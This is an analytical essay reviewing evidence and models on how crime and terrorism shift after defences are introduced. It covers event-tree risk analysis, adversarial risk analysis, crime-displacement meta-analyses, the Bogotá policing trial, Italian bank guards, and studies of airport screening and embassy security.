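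The example is extreme, and it doesn't explain why the elite chose A a thousand times and B only 11 times if B is so much easier. Perhaps A does more damage, or perhaps good opportunities for B are rare. If they are rare, most of the displaced elite would find no opening, and the 91 percent wouldn't apply to them. But an analyst can ask this question only after separating the two groups, which the threat × vulnerability × consequence formula doesn't require.

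Patience also distorts success rates. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is above a threshold. A patient attacker will have a higher success rate than an impatient one against the same target and guards. A defence that makes attackers wait longer for a good day could therefore reduce the number of attempts while raising the success rate of the rest. An analyst who looked only at the success rate would think the defence had failed.

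### The dispute over event trees

Much of this argument grew out of the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of biological attacks, which treated terrorists' decisions as random events. It used an event tree, a diagram in which each branch represents something that could happen next and the analyst assigns it a probability.

The National Academies committee that reviewed the assessment in 2008 concluded that its rankings of biological agents were probably biased, by an amount that nobody could determine. It advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. It also proposed models in which attack probabilities come out of the calculation and don't go in as expert guesses:

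- A decision tree keeps most of the original diagram, but at each fork that belongs to the terrorist, the terrorist takes the branch with the highest expected damage.
- A three-stage optimisation lets the defender invest, then lets the attacker see the investment and pick the most damaging attack, and finally lets the defender limit the damage with whatever is already in place.
- A game-theory model draws many random sets of payoffs, solves the game for each set and counts how often each decision is the best one.

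The committee warned that each of the three approaches might be insufficient alone, and that nobody yet knew how long the game-theory model would take to run on a problem of realistic size. The decision tree is less useful for estimating net effects because the committee, to make it manageable, removed the stage for how often terrorist groups attack, where a drop in the number of attacks would have appeared. The committee also relied on the assumption that terrorists want to maximise the damage that defenders want to minimise. This assumption, which the committee supported by citing a captured al-Qaeda manual, rules out backfire.

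Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the older approach. They call the expected consequences of an attack "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" and recommend event trees for organising the very large number of possible attacks. They agree that terrorists adapt, so they propose estimating probabilities under today's defences and then again for each new defence. They give the example of shoulder-fired missiles. Analysts expected countermeasures on airliners to discourage terrorists from trying such missiles, so the probability of an attempt should fall along with the probability of success.

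Asking experts to put numbers on what attackers will do next can expose large disagreements that verbal judgments conceal. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 80–20 in favour to 80–20 against. Ezell and colleagues say that experts find comparisons easier than absolute probabilities, and may be able to judge whether a dirty bomb is more likely than an improvised nuclear weapon even if they can't estimate the annual probability of either.

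Brown and Cox reply that experts estimate an attack's probability from what they know, but whether it happens depends on what the attacker knows. Publishing a ranking of attacks might even make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and a terrorist who learns of the ranking avoids the top two as too well guarded and the bottom two as too difficult. The terrorist then picks the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely never happen.

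Ezell responded in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their logic is right, but an invented counterexample shows only that a method can mislead, not how often it does. Ezell's doubt about scale also applies to their own proposals.

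In an evaluation of a crisis-warning system built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, naive models that relied largely on the recent past came close to the programme's target of 80 percent accuracy. But according to the evaluation, models that use only the past miss every new outbreak of conflict and every end to one. A forecast of attackers' choices that extrapolates from past attacks has the same weakness. It may do well for years and then fail when a new defence changes those choices, which is when the defender needs it.

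The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests about how to estimate what a defence achieves, since both want the probabilities to change when the defence does. An event tree can include the new probabilities, but somebody has to supply them, and Ezell and colleagues concede that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a defence or are adjusting to it. They suggest showing decision-makers the revised risk beside the baseline, which is sensible as long as nobody reads the baseline as the defence's net effect.

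### Simulating the attacker's decision

An analyst can treat a terrorist's choice as something the defender is uncertain about or as a decision the terrorist makes. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compares the two approaches on an example of screening shipping containers for radioactive material. Adversarial risk analysis combines them. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua) presents it as a way to advise a defender who knows something about the attackers, but not enough to predict them.

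They reject ordinary game theory for this purpose because it usually requires each side to know the other's aims and beliefs, or at least to share the same probabilities about them. Terrorists and governments both work hard to hide this information from each other. They also object to the kind of proportional rule that McGill and colleagues use, in which an attacker picks an option a fifth of the time if it is worth a fifth of the total. An attacker who wants the highest expected payoff would choose the best option every time.

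Their method replaces the proportional rule with a simulation:

1. The defender writes down a range of plausible values for the attacker's payoffs and for the attacker's beliefs about the chance of success.
2. A computer draws one set of values from those ranges, which amounts to inventing one possible attacker.
3. It finds the option with the highest expected payoff for that attacker.
4. It repeats this thousands of times. The proportion of runs in which an option comes out best is the defender's probability that the real attacker will choose it.

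In one example, the American government decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking. The government thinks a hijacking would succeed 80 percent of the time without marshals and 10 percent with them. It considers two classes of terrorist, the second more inclined to expect marshals. A simulation gives an 84 percent chance that the first class would attack and a 39 percent chance that the second would. Weighting the classes 0.8 and 0.2 gives an overall 75 percent chance of an attempt. On a scale from 0 to 100, the expected value to the government is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

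That 75 percent is the same with or without marshals, because the terrorists in this version can't see what the government has done, so the actual deployment can't deter them. The example also has no second target for them to move to. Estimating substitution requires the sequential version of the method, in which attackers observe the defence before they choose. The analyst can simulate each attacker's choice twice, once without the defence and once with it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 simulated burglars choose the warehouses when there are no alarms. If, with alarms, 250 of those 500 go elsewhere and 100 stay at home, then d is 0.5 and q is 0.2.

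Simulating the same attackers twice also handles targets that are nearly identical. A burglar who values bulk goods will rate both warehouse estates highly, so if one is protected, he will move to the other across the road without the analyst having to group the two. Because the simulation records which burglars moved, it can assign them their own skill and expected harm.

Attackers' inferences can matter more than the defender's actions. In another example by Rios and Rios Insua, a defender has divided guards equally between two sites but believes that the attacker thinks Site 1 has more. The attacker will see any transfer and attack the site that looks weaker. The defender's best move is to shift 15 percent of all the guards from Site 1 to Site 2. Site 2 then has 65 percent of the guards, but the attacker still strikes it with a probability of 94 percent. A larger transfer would reveal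 that Site 1 is weaker and send the attacker there.

The ranges in the first step are the weak point. To predict the attacker, the defender may need to estimate what the attacker thinks the defender will do, which may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop at the level where the information runs out, give it a deliberately vague distribution, and check whether the advice changes with that distribution. They accept that real problems could have hundreds of possible decisions and that the full calculation could become intractable. The assumption that attackers maximise expected payoff is also open to question, though they cite research suggesting that terrorists tend to use their limited resources where they expect to cause significant damage.

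### What each method needs

| Method | What the analyst must supply | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | A weight for every option, including no attack, before and after the defence | Near copies; shares change with how finely the analyst divides the options |
| Grouped shares | The same weights, the groups, and how much a group loses when one member is defended | Attackers who see different similarities from the analyst |
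| Event tree, revised for each defence | Expert probabilities for every branch, collected again for each proposed defence | Attackers who know things the experts don't |
| Damage-maximising attacker | Success chance and harm for every option under every defence, and the attacker's resources | Attackers with other aims or mistaken beliefs |
| Robust choice | Harm for every option, and a list of what attackers might know | Options missing from the list; far-fetched cases on it |
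| Adversarial risk analysis | Ranges for the attackers' payoffs, costs and beliefs | Ranges with little evidence behind them; heavy computation |

All of these methods still need evidence about what attackers did when defenders blocked an option in the past. That evidence can also be used to estimate the no-burglary weight. Suppose an earlier set of alarms drove 100 burglaries a year out of warehouses, and 60 of them reappeared at shops and houses. Under proportional shifting, the missing 40 percent equals the no-burglary weight divided by the total weight of the remaining options, including no burglary. If shops have a weight of 20 and houses 10, the no-burglary weight must be 20. If 90 burglaries had reappeared, it would be 3.3, and the same model would predict that the next set of alarms will deter almost nobody.

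## Displacement measured after crime and fraud prevention

Evaluators have looked for displacement after hundreds of burglary-prevention schemes, police patrols and security upgrades, and have usually found less than sceptics expected. But nearly half of the tests in the best-known review looked only at whether crime moved to another place, usually the streets next to the protected ones. Most evaluations were also too small to measure how much crime moved.

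### How often evaluators find displacement

Situational crime prevention uses measures such as better locks or lighting to make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding where it happens. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such schemes. Many evaluations checked several areas, offences or forms of displacement, so together they contained 574 tests. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the tests and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent.

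The 26 percent is a share of tests, not of crimes, so entering 0.26 as the displaced fraction d in a risk model is a mistake. A test that found one displaced burglary counts as much as a test that found a hundred. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each test was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that readers should treat the percentages as a general guide.

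Guerette and Bowers could estimate a net result for only the 13 evaluations that had enough data. When crime moved to nearby places in these 13, it tended to rise less there than it fell in the treated area, so the schemes still reduced crime on average.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* divides 572 of the tests by type:

| What offenders might change | Tests | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
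|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only in the tests of place. In the other 300 tests, displacement appeared in 28 percent and diffusion in 17 percent, so the familiar claim that diffusion is at least as likely as displacement depends on the tests of place. Evaluators may have checked for a new method or target mainly when they already suspected one, which would raise the displacement figures in the lower rows. Even so, the table gives little support for assuming that offenders who stay in the same area will not change what they do there.

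Counting studies instead of tests gives a higher figure. CREST reviewed research published up to March 2021 and found some displacement in 38 (55 percent) of the 69 studies that looked for it. The evaluations Guerette and Bowers reviewed averaged more than five tests each, and a study with that many tests has several chances to find displacement at least once.

CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it, and concluded that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That comparison is weak because fewer than half as many studies looked for diffusion as for displacement, and researchers may have been more likely to look for diffusion when they already saw signs of it in their data. Bowers and colleagues found a similar imbalance in policing research. About half of the 44 studies they reviewed gave no result for diffusion, while only 7 percent gave none for displacement.

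### How much crime changes nearby

Bowers and colleagues could calculate effect sizes for 16 of their 44 studies, all of police work concentrated on particular places. They used a ratio of crime counts:

Odds ratio = (area before × control after) ÷ (area after × control before)

Suppose crime falls from 100 to 60 in the treated area while the control area stays at 1,000. Dividing the treated area's before-to-after ratio by the control area's gives 1.67. The inverse, 0.6, means the treated area had 60% of the crime predicted by the control area's trend. When the same calculation is done for the surrounding area, a result above 1 suggests diffusion and one below 1 suggests displacement.

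Some studies reported several results. The average ratio was 1.39 for treated areas and 1.14 for surrounding areas when the most favourable results were used, and 1.15 and 1.04 when the least favourable were used. Crime near the treated areas was therefore between 4 and 12 percent lower than expected, although only the 12 percent figure was statistically significant.

The averages for groups of studies show more variation:

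| Studies | Treated areas | Surrounding areas (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials (5) | 1.34 | 1.15 (1.01–1.33) |
| Non-randomised studies (11) | 1.08 | 1.01 (0.97–1.05) |
| Problem-oriented and community policing (6) | 1.20 | 1.07 (0.99–1.17) |
| More officers in the area (8) | 1.19 | 1.00 (0.96–1.10) |

The randomised trials are the best evidence here for diffusion. Extra officers reduced crime where they patrolled but on average had no effect nearby. Problem-oriented policing, in which police identify the cause of a recurring problem and design a response to it, may have done slightly better nearby, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

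A small percentage change in the surrounding area can outweigh a larger one in the treated area, because the surrounding area often has more crime in total. The least favourable averages are ratios of 1.15 for the treated area and 1.04 for the surrounding area. If the two areas would have had 100 and 300 crimes without the police operation, these ratios imply 87 crimes in the treated area, a fall of 13, and 288 in the surrounding area, a fall of 12. But the 95 percent interval for the surrounding area's ratio runs from 0.95 to 1.13, and a ratio of 0.95 would mean 316 crimes there. That rise of 16 would exceed the fall of 13 in the treated area, so the average result does not rule out complete displacement.

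Another weakness is that 11 of the 16 studies compared both the treated and surrounding areas with a single control area. If crime happened to rise in that control area, both of the other areas would appear to improve, which would look the same as diffusion. In the few studies that had a separate control for the surrounding area, Bowers and colleagues found that using it reduced the estimated benefit there, though the benefit was still significant. They also acknowledge that arrests might explain some of the fall in both areas, since an offender in custody can't commit burglaries in either.

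A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), covers 43 non-randomised studies of areas larger than crime hot spots. Its meta-analysis of 20 of them found a significant fall in crime on average and no significant displacement or diffusion. Less crime should be displaced out of a large area, because an offender who moves a few streets may still be inside it. The effect measured inside the area already includes such moves, so it should be closer to the net effect than in a study of a single street corner.

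### The Bogotá experiment

*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2016 trial in Bogotá that was large enough to look for small changes across many streets. The researchers worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 street segments (stretches of street between two intersections) to more policing, better city services, both or neither. For eight months, police increased their patrols on 756 segments from about 92 to 169 minutes a day. The city assigned 201 segments to street cleaning and better lighting, and 75 of these also received the extra patrols.

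The city added no police officers. Officers in each patrol area spent more time on two of its roughly 130 segments, which reduced patrol time on every other segment by only about a minute a day. A loss of patrols was therefore unlikely to explain any rise in crime nearby. The extra patrols also had no measurable effect on arrests, so Blattman and colleagues could largely discount the possibility that crime fell because offenders were in custody.

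Blattman and colleagues compared streets by their distance from treated ones. Crime within 250 metres differed from crime farther away, but they found no significant difference between streets 250 to 500 metres away and those beyond 500, so they counted only streets within 250 metres as exposed to spillovers. In the crowded centre, almost every street is that close to a treated one under any random assignment, so ordinary significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. The researchers therefore simulated the random assignment thousands of times to estimate how often chance alone would produce results as large as theirs.

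Extra patrols reduced reported crime on treated streets by 13 percent and city services by 18 percent, though chance could easily explain either result. Together they prevented about 101 crimes. On nearby streets, extra patrols were associated with 0.017 more crimes per street over the eight months. Across 52,095 such streets, that adds up to 872 crimes. Including city services brings the increase to 914, for a net rise of 813 crimes, about 2 percent of all crime reported in the city.

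| Reported crime in the city | Estimated change over eight months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crime | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicide and sexual assault only | −60 | −176 to +56 |

Taken literally, the estimates mean that nine crimes appeared nearby for every crime prevented on a treated street. Substitution alone can hardly explain that, because displaced offenders would have had to commit nine times as many crimes as before. Chance probably accounts for much of the excess.

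*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), the journal version, concludes in its abstract that the experiment can rule out a fall of more than 2 percent in the city's total crime. This is weaker evidence of displacement than it sounds, because even eliminating all crime on the treated streets, and displacing none of it, would have reduced the city's total by only 1.6 percent. Untreated streets averaged 0.743 reported crimes over the eight months, so the 882 treated streets would have had roughly 655 of the city's 40,000 or so. The interval for all crime includes both a fall of 101 crimes, which would mean no displacement, and zero, which would mean complete displacement. The experiment can't distinguish between them, but it does rule out very large diffusion.

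In *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Tobón, one of the researchers, explained to Méndez Beck why displacement is hard to detect. Suppose police treat 50 hot spots that had 10 crimes each, and all the crime there disappears. If those 500 crimes spread evenly over 20 neighbouring streets per hot spot, each of those streets gains half a crime. An evaluator would find a clear fall of 10 crimes at each hot spot and an uncertain rise of 0.5 on each neighbouring street, and might report success with no significant displacement, although no crime had been prevented.

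The estimates by type of crime show a rise in property crime and a fall in violent crime, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who finds police on one street still wants money and tries another, while someone who would have committed violence in a moment of anger may calm down. If so, the programme could have reduced total harm even while increasing the number of crimes, because homicides and sexual assaults do much more harm than thefts. But the intervals for both violent-crime estimates include zero.

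The 75 streets that received both treatments had 57 percent less reported crime, a statistically significant difference. However, these streets had more crime before the treatments began, and the result is not significant unless the analysis adjusts for such differences. Blattman and colleagues estimate that if all 882 treated streets had received both treatments, there would have been 373 fewer crimes on those streets but 664 more in the city as a whole.

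The Bogotá results conflict less with the American studies than the headline figures suggest. The average beneficial spillover in an earlier meta-analysis of mostly American hot spots policing studies lies just inside Blattman and colleagues' 90 percent interval for Bogotá. The median hot spots study has fewer than 30 treated places, and some measure spillovers only one or two blocks away, so they could have missed the spillovers the Bogotá researchers were looking for. Blattman and colleagues also cite clearer displacement in Mexico, where drug traffickers moved to nearby municipalities after crackdowns, and in India, where drunk drivers took other routes to avoid police checkpoints. In both cases people had a strong reason to continue and an easy alternative.

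### Banks with and without guards

Italian bank robberies provide one of the few direct measurements of how much crime a defence displaces. *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2021) uses the dates and locations of every bank robbery in Italy over a decade and the dates when banks hired guards. A guard lowered a bank's chance of being robbed by 35 to 40 percent, but additional robberies of unguarded banks nearby offset more than half of that reduction.

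Suppose a group of banks would have had 100 robberies and guards prevent 40 of them, but more than 20 of those then happen at other banks. The net reduction is fewer than 20. An evaluator who used the unguarded neighbours as the control area would miss the displacement and overstate the guards' benefit.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* reports that extensive security improvements at Australian banks reduced bank robberies, with no sign of more robberies of corner shops, petrol stations, betting shops, motels or people in the street. The extent of the improvements may explain the difference from Italy. An Italian robber deterred by a guard could find an unguarded bank nearby with similar cash and a similar layout. If most banks in an area are secure, a robber has to settle for a shop's till or learn a different kind of robbery.

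The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives three similar examples. New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, with no evidence that fraudsters took up other likely crimes. Better security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles reduced robberies at the machines without a visible rise in bank or other robberies. After street closures and intensive policing at a prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up prostitution, which they had entered mainly because it was an easy way to earn money. These cases show that displacement is not inevitable, although evaluators may have missed some of it.

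The Center expects more displacement when offenders are highly motivated, know other places and methods well, and have suitable targets nearby. All three were probably true of bank robbers in Italy. A casual shoplifter has little reason to cross town when the local supermarket improves its security. This explanation fits the cases, although explaining a study's results this way is easier than predicting them.

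### Chip cards and online payments

Chips make payment cards much harder to copy than magnetic stripes, whose data a fraudster can copy onto a blank card. But a fraudster can still type a stolen card number into a website without presenting the chip, so online fraud is an obvious substitute.

Online fraud also grows when people shop online more, so an increase after chip cards are introduced is not enough to show substitution. A hypothetical example shows how to separate the two causes. Suppose that before chip cards, counterfeit cards cost banks $50 million a year and online fraud cost $20 million on $10 billion of online sales, a rate of 0.2 percent. Five years later, counterfeit fraud is $10 million, online sales have doubled to $20 billion, and online fraud is $60 million.

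Online fraud has risen by $40 million, the same amount by which counterfeit fraud has fallen. But growth in online shopping explains $20 million of that rise, because at the old rate of 0.2 percent, fraud would have grown from $20 million to $40 million as sales reached $20 billion. The remaining $20 million, half of the fall in counterfeit fraud, could be substitution.

Even this half is uncertain, because the calculation assumes that the rate of online fraud would have stayed the same without the chips. It understates substitution if the rate would have fallen because merchants were getting better at screening orders, and overstates it if the rate would have risen because large thefts of card data were making card numbers cheaper. A comparison with a country that introduced chips later helps if online shopping grew similarly in both countries.

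The growth of online shopping can also cause substitution, because it gives fraudsters more places to use stolen card numbers. The same chip might therefore displace little fraud in a country where few people shop online, but much more there ten years later if online shopping has grown.

### Visible locks and hidden trackers

A defence against car theft can help or harm owners who don't have it, depending on whether thieves can see which cars do. In another invented example, a town has 1,000 similar cars and 100 thefts a year, so each car has a 10 percent chance of being stolen.

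Suppose thieves steal 100 of every 1,000 cars, and the owners of 300 of those 1,000 then fit a bright steering-wheel lock. Thieves can see which cars have one. If they all choose other cars, the locked cars are safe, but there are still 100 thefts, now spread over 700 cars. The risk to each car without a lock rises from 10 to 14.3 percent.

Now suppose that those 300 owners fit hidden trackers instead, which help police find the stolen car and sometimes the thief. Thieves know that some cars have trackers but can't tell which, so stealing any car becomes more dangerous. If some thieves give up and thefts fall from 100 to 80, every car's risk of theft falls to 8 percent. The 300 owners with trackers suffer 6 fewer thefts, and the 700 without them suffer 14 fewer.

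| | Protected cars stolen | Unprotected cars stolen | Total thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No devices | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Visible locks | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden trackers | 24 | 56 | 80 |

A study that compared protected and unprotected cars would rank the devices in the wrong order. The visible locks would seem perfect, because cars with them would have a theft risk of zero and cars without them a risk of 14.3 percent. The hidden trackers would seem useless, because the risk would be 8 percent with or without them. Measuring the net effect requires comparing whole towns or periods with different numbers of trackers.

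Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter for finding stolen cars, is a well-known example of a precaution that also benefits car owners who don't buy it. Ayres and Levitt (1998) call this kind of benefit a positive externality in the title of their study, *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. Because buyers pay the full price but receive only part of the benefit, too few people are likely to buy a transmitter.

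Thieves can switch to unprotected cars only if they can tell which cars are protected, which they can sometimes do without seeing the device. If a manufacturer fits a hidden tracker to every car of one model and advertises it, thieves know to avoid that model and can steal another. Hidden trackers can also displace thieves to a town where nobody sells the trackers, or to another kind of crime. The guards at Italian banks were like the visible locks, because a robber could tell a guarded bank from an unguarded one before choosing.

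### The range that the evidence supports

These results are most usefully compared by the number of crimes that appear elsewhere for each crime prevented at the protected place, which is the displacement quotient with its sign reversed. A negative number means diffusion. For the same offence at nearby places, the evidence supports a range from slightly below zero to a little above one half. The policing studies reviewed by Bowers and colleagues are mostly at the lower end, and Maheshri and Mastrobuoni's estimate for Italian banks is at the upper end. Values near one remain possible, especially for offenders who want money and have similar unprotected targets nearby. Bogotá's figure of nine is too uncertain to justify a wider range.

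For changes of target, method, time or offence, Guerette and Bowers's review reports only how often tests found displacement, which was between 22 and 36 percent of the time. Those percentages can't be converted into the share of crimes displaced.

An analyst should apply the range for nearby places, like the quotient, to a measured local effect. The range does not describe the displaced fraction d, which counts attempts.

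## Substitution measured after counter-terrorism measures

A robber who finds a guard at one Italian bank can try the next one, but a would-be hijacker can't easily switch airports when every airport in the country screens its passengers. Researchers have therefore looked for terrorists changing their method instead of their location. American airports began searching passengers for weapons in January 1973. Time's *American Notes Eureka Something Works* reported that hijackers took no US domestic airliners in the first five months.

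Most of the evidence on what terrorists switched to after counter-terrorism measures comes from two economists, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, who repeatedly analyzed the same records of attacks. Their papers therefore provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate studies would.

### Estimating several kinds of attack together

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. An attack is transnational if its perpetrators, victims or targets involve more than one country. The counts came from Edward Mickolus's chronology, which was based on news reports and later became the ITERATE database.

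Earlier researchers tested separately whether the count of each kind of attack shifted after a new policy. These tests can show that hijackings fell and kidnappings rose, but they treat the two as unrelated. Enders and Sandler used vector autoregression, a set of linked equations with one for each kind of attack. Each equation predicts the current quarter's count from recent counts of all kinds of attack and a variable S that switches from 0 to 1 when a policy begins.

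An invented example with two kinds of attack shows how this works:

Hijackings = 8 + 0.2 × last quarter's hijackings − 4 × S

Kidnappings = 1 + 0.5 × last quarter's kidnappings + 0.1 × last quarter's hijackings + 2 × S

Before screening, these equations settle at 10 hijackings and 4 kidnappings a quarter. In the first quarter of screening, hijackings fall to 6 and kidnappings rise to 6. Those new counts feed into the next quarter's predictions, and the equations eventually settle at 5 hijackings and 7 kidnappings. Screening then prevents 5 hijackings a quarter and adds 3 kidnappings, or 0.6 kidnappings for each hijacking prevented.

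The 0.1 in the second equation means that kidnappings tend to rise and fall with hijackings, perhaps because a successful campaign encourages both. Economists call such attacks complements. Without that link, kidnappings would have risen by 4. A defence against one kind of attack can therefore push attackers towards another kind while also reducing it, and joint estimation can separate the two effects.

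Enders and Sandler found strong evidence that some types of attack are substitutes and others are complements. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but there were more assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside hostage. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) had already reported fewer hijackings and more hostage-taking of other kinds.

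In *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a later article from Enders's university, Bocchino reports that Enders found "a 1-1 substitution" into other complex operations such as kidnappings. According to the article, metal detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the number of terrorist incidents. This claim is stronger than the 1993 paper's summary, which gives no ratio and reports that attacks on diplomats also fell.

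One-for-one substitution doesn't follow from the theory behind these studies either. *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (Enders and Sandler, 2001) models a group that divides its money and people between attacks and legal activities such as propaganda, and then divides the attack share among kinds of attack. If hijacking becomes harder, the group can spend more on kidnapping or more on propaganda. Legal activity has the same role as staying at home in the burglary model, and researchers have to estimate from data how much of the effort goes to it.

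### What the Campbell review measured

In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a systematic review for the social policy research network the Campbell Collaboration, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) tried to collect all the rigorous evidence on counter-terrorism measures. Among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, they found seven evaluations of such measures that met a moderate standard of rigour. Five of these covered metal detectors and other airport screening.

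| Outcome after airport screening | Average change per period | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other attacks | +6.75 | +3.68 to +9.82 |
| All estimates together | −0.96 | −2.91 to +1.00 |

At first sight this confirms the one-for-one claim, since about six hijackings disappeared and about seven other attacks took their place. (The interval for hijackings isn't centred on its average, so one of those three numbers is probably a misprint.)

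But the five studies are far from independent. Two are the papers by Enders, Sandler and their co-author described above. The others are a study by Cauley and Im of 1968 to 1979, a later paper by Enders and Sandler on 1970 to 1996, and a study by Landes of American hijackings from 1961 to 1976. All except Landes used versions of Mickolus's chronology, and their years overlap heavily. Of the 16 main estimates that Lum and colleagues plotted for airport screening, 13 came from papers by Enders and Sandler, with or without Cauley. If the chronology missed attacks in the early years, or if something else drove up kidnappings in 1973, nearly all the estimates would share the error.

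The averages also don't give the combined rise in all other attacks, which a risk analyst needs. The 6.75 is an average over separate estimates for bombings, hostage-taking, assassinations and so on. If three of these categories did not overlap and each rose by 6.75, there would be about 20 more attacks. But some categories do overlap. An assassination also counts as an incident with a death, so the same killing can contribute to two estimates.

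The combined figure of −0.96 has a similar problem. It is a weighted average of the estimates for hijackings and for everything else, so it would have changed if the researchers had tested more categories of bombing, even if the attacks had been the same. It doesn't estimate the change in total attacks, and its lack of statistical significance doesn't show that the total stayed the same.

The length of the "period" also varies. Cauley and Im counted attacks by month and the others by quarter, so two attacks per period in their study is the same rate as six in the others. Lum and colleagues acknowledge these problems, warning that the estimates may not be independent and describing their pooling as illustrative.

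CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works in crime prevention, rates airport screening "Promising" because it reduced hijackings. Its summary also reports that other attacks rose and that the combined effect was not significant. The rating therefore reflects only the effect on hijackings and omits the doubt about the net effect.

### Embassies and the people who work in them

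The United States began strengthening its embassies in the 1970s. Enders and Sandler found that, in the long run, barricade missions fell and assassinations rose. The likely reason, according to Bocchino, is that terrorists who could no longer get into the embassy attacked its staff outside the grounds. Enders, Sandler and Cauley also concluded, in *Assessing the impact of terrorist-thwarting policies*, that the extra security left diplomats at somewhat greater risk.

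This substitution matters more than its size suggests because attacks on embassies had usually injured nobody, as Enders and Sandler noted in 2001. Suppose, for illustration, that terrorists attack embassies 10 times a year and one of those attacks kills one person. Stronger walls stop all 10, and the terrorists instead attempt 4 assassinations, 2 of which succeed. Deaths have doubled from 1 to 2, but an analyst who had only the count of attacks would call the walls a success because attacks fell from 10 to 4.

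The Campbell review found no significant average effect of protecting embassies and diplomats, with a change of −0.45 attacks per period (interval −2.17 to +1.27). Lum and colleagues concluded that these measures did not appear to reduce attacks on the protected targets, but the average does not establish this because it combines hostage-taking and assassinations with hijackings, threats and bombings. The average would be near zero if protecting embassies had no effect, but also if it prevented sieges and led to an equal number of assassinations.

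### Deaths per attack

The comparison between hijackings and kidnappings depends even more on how much harm each attack does. Transnational terrorism killed an average of about 400 to 500 people a year in the three decades before September 2001, according to Enders and Sandler. ITERATE lists 12,569 transnational incidents for 1968 to 2003, or about 350 a year. Dividing deaths by incidents gives a rough estimate of a little over one death per incident, though the two figures come from different sources.

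The four hijackings of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, or about 750 each. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, calculate that the total equalled the deaths from all transnational terrorist attacks from 1988 through 2000. If screening in the 1970s and 1980s had prevented even one attack on that scale, it would have saved more lives than hundreds of additional kidnappings were likely to take. But nobody knows whether it did, and an analyst working in 1990 would have found no comparable attack in the records.

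The average harm from each kind of attack is therefore a poor guide when a single day can dominate it. Harm also depends on who is attacking. Gaibulloev and Sandler point out that left-wing groups generally wanted to limit casualties, whereas the religious fundamentalist groups that became dominant in the 1990s wanted to maximise them. Much of the evidence on metal detectors predates that shift. A hijacker who wants to trade passengers for prisoners may do about as much harm as a kidnapper with the same aim, but one who wants to crash the plane does far more.

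Counting only attacks that kill someone is a partial remedy. Enders and Sandler recommend basing policy evaluations on these counts, partly because they follow more predictable patterns than counts of harmless incidents. The Campbell review lists incidents with deaths or injuries among the outcomes that rose after airport screening, which is more worrying than a rise in threats or hoaxes. But a fatal incident counts once whether it kills one person or a hundred, and the only person killed may be the terrorist.

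### Deadlier attacks and softer targets in later years

If defences pushed terrorists towards more harmful methods, one would expect fewer but deadlier attacks. Sandler and Enders found that transnational incidents became less frequent after the Cold War but more likely to kill or injure. According to the US National Science Foundation, they attributed this partly to how governments respond to terrorist threats and partly to a growing number of religious groups and amateurs.

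The change in attackers makes it difficult to tell how much the defences contributed to deadlier attacks. In 1980, 2 of 64 active terrorist groups were religious; in 1995, 25 of 58 were. The share of incidents with casualties rose by 17 percentage points after fundamentalist terrorism began to spread at the end of 1979. Both trends would probably have made attacks deadlier even if no embassy had been fortified.

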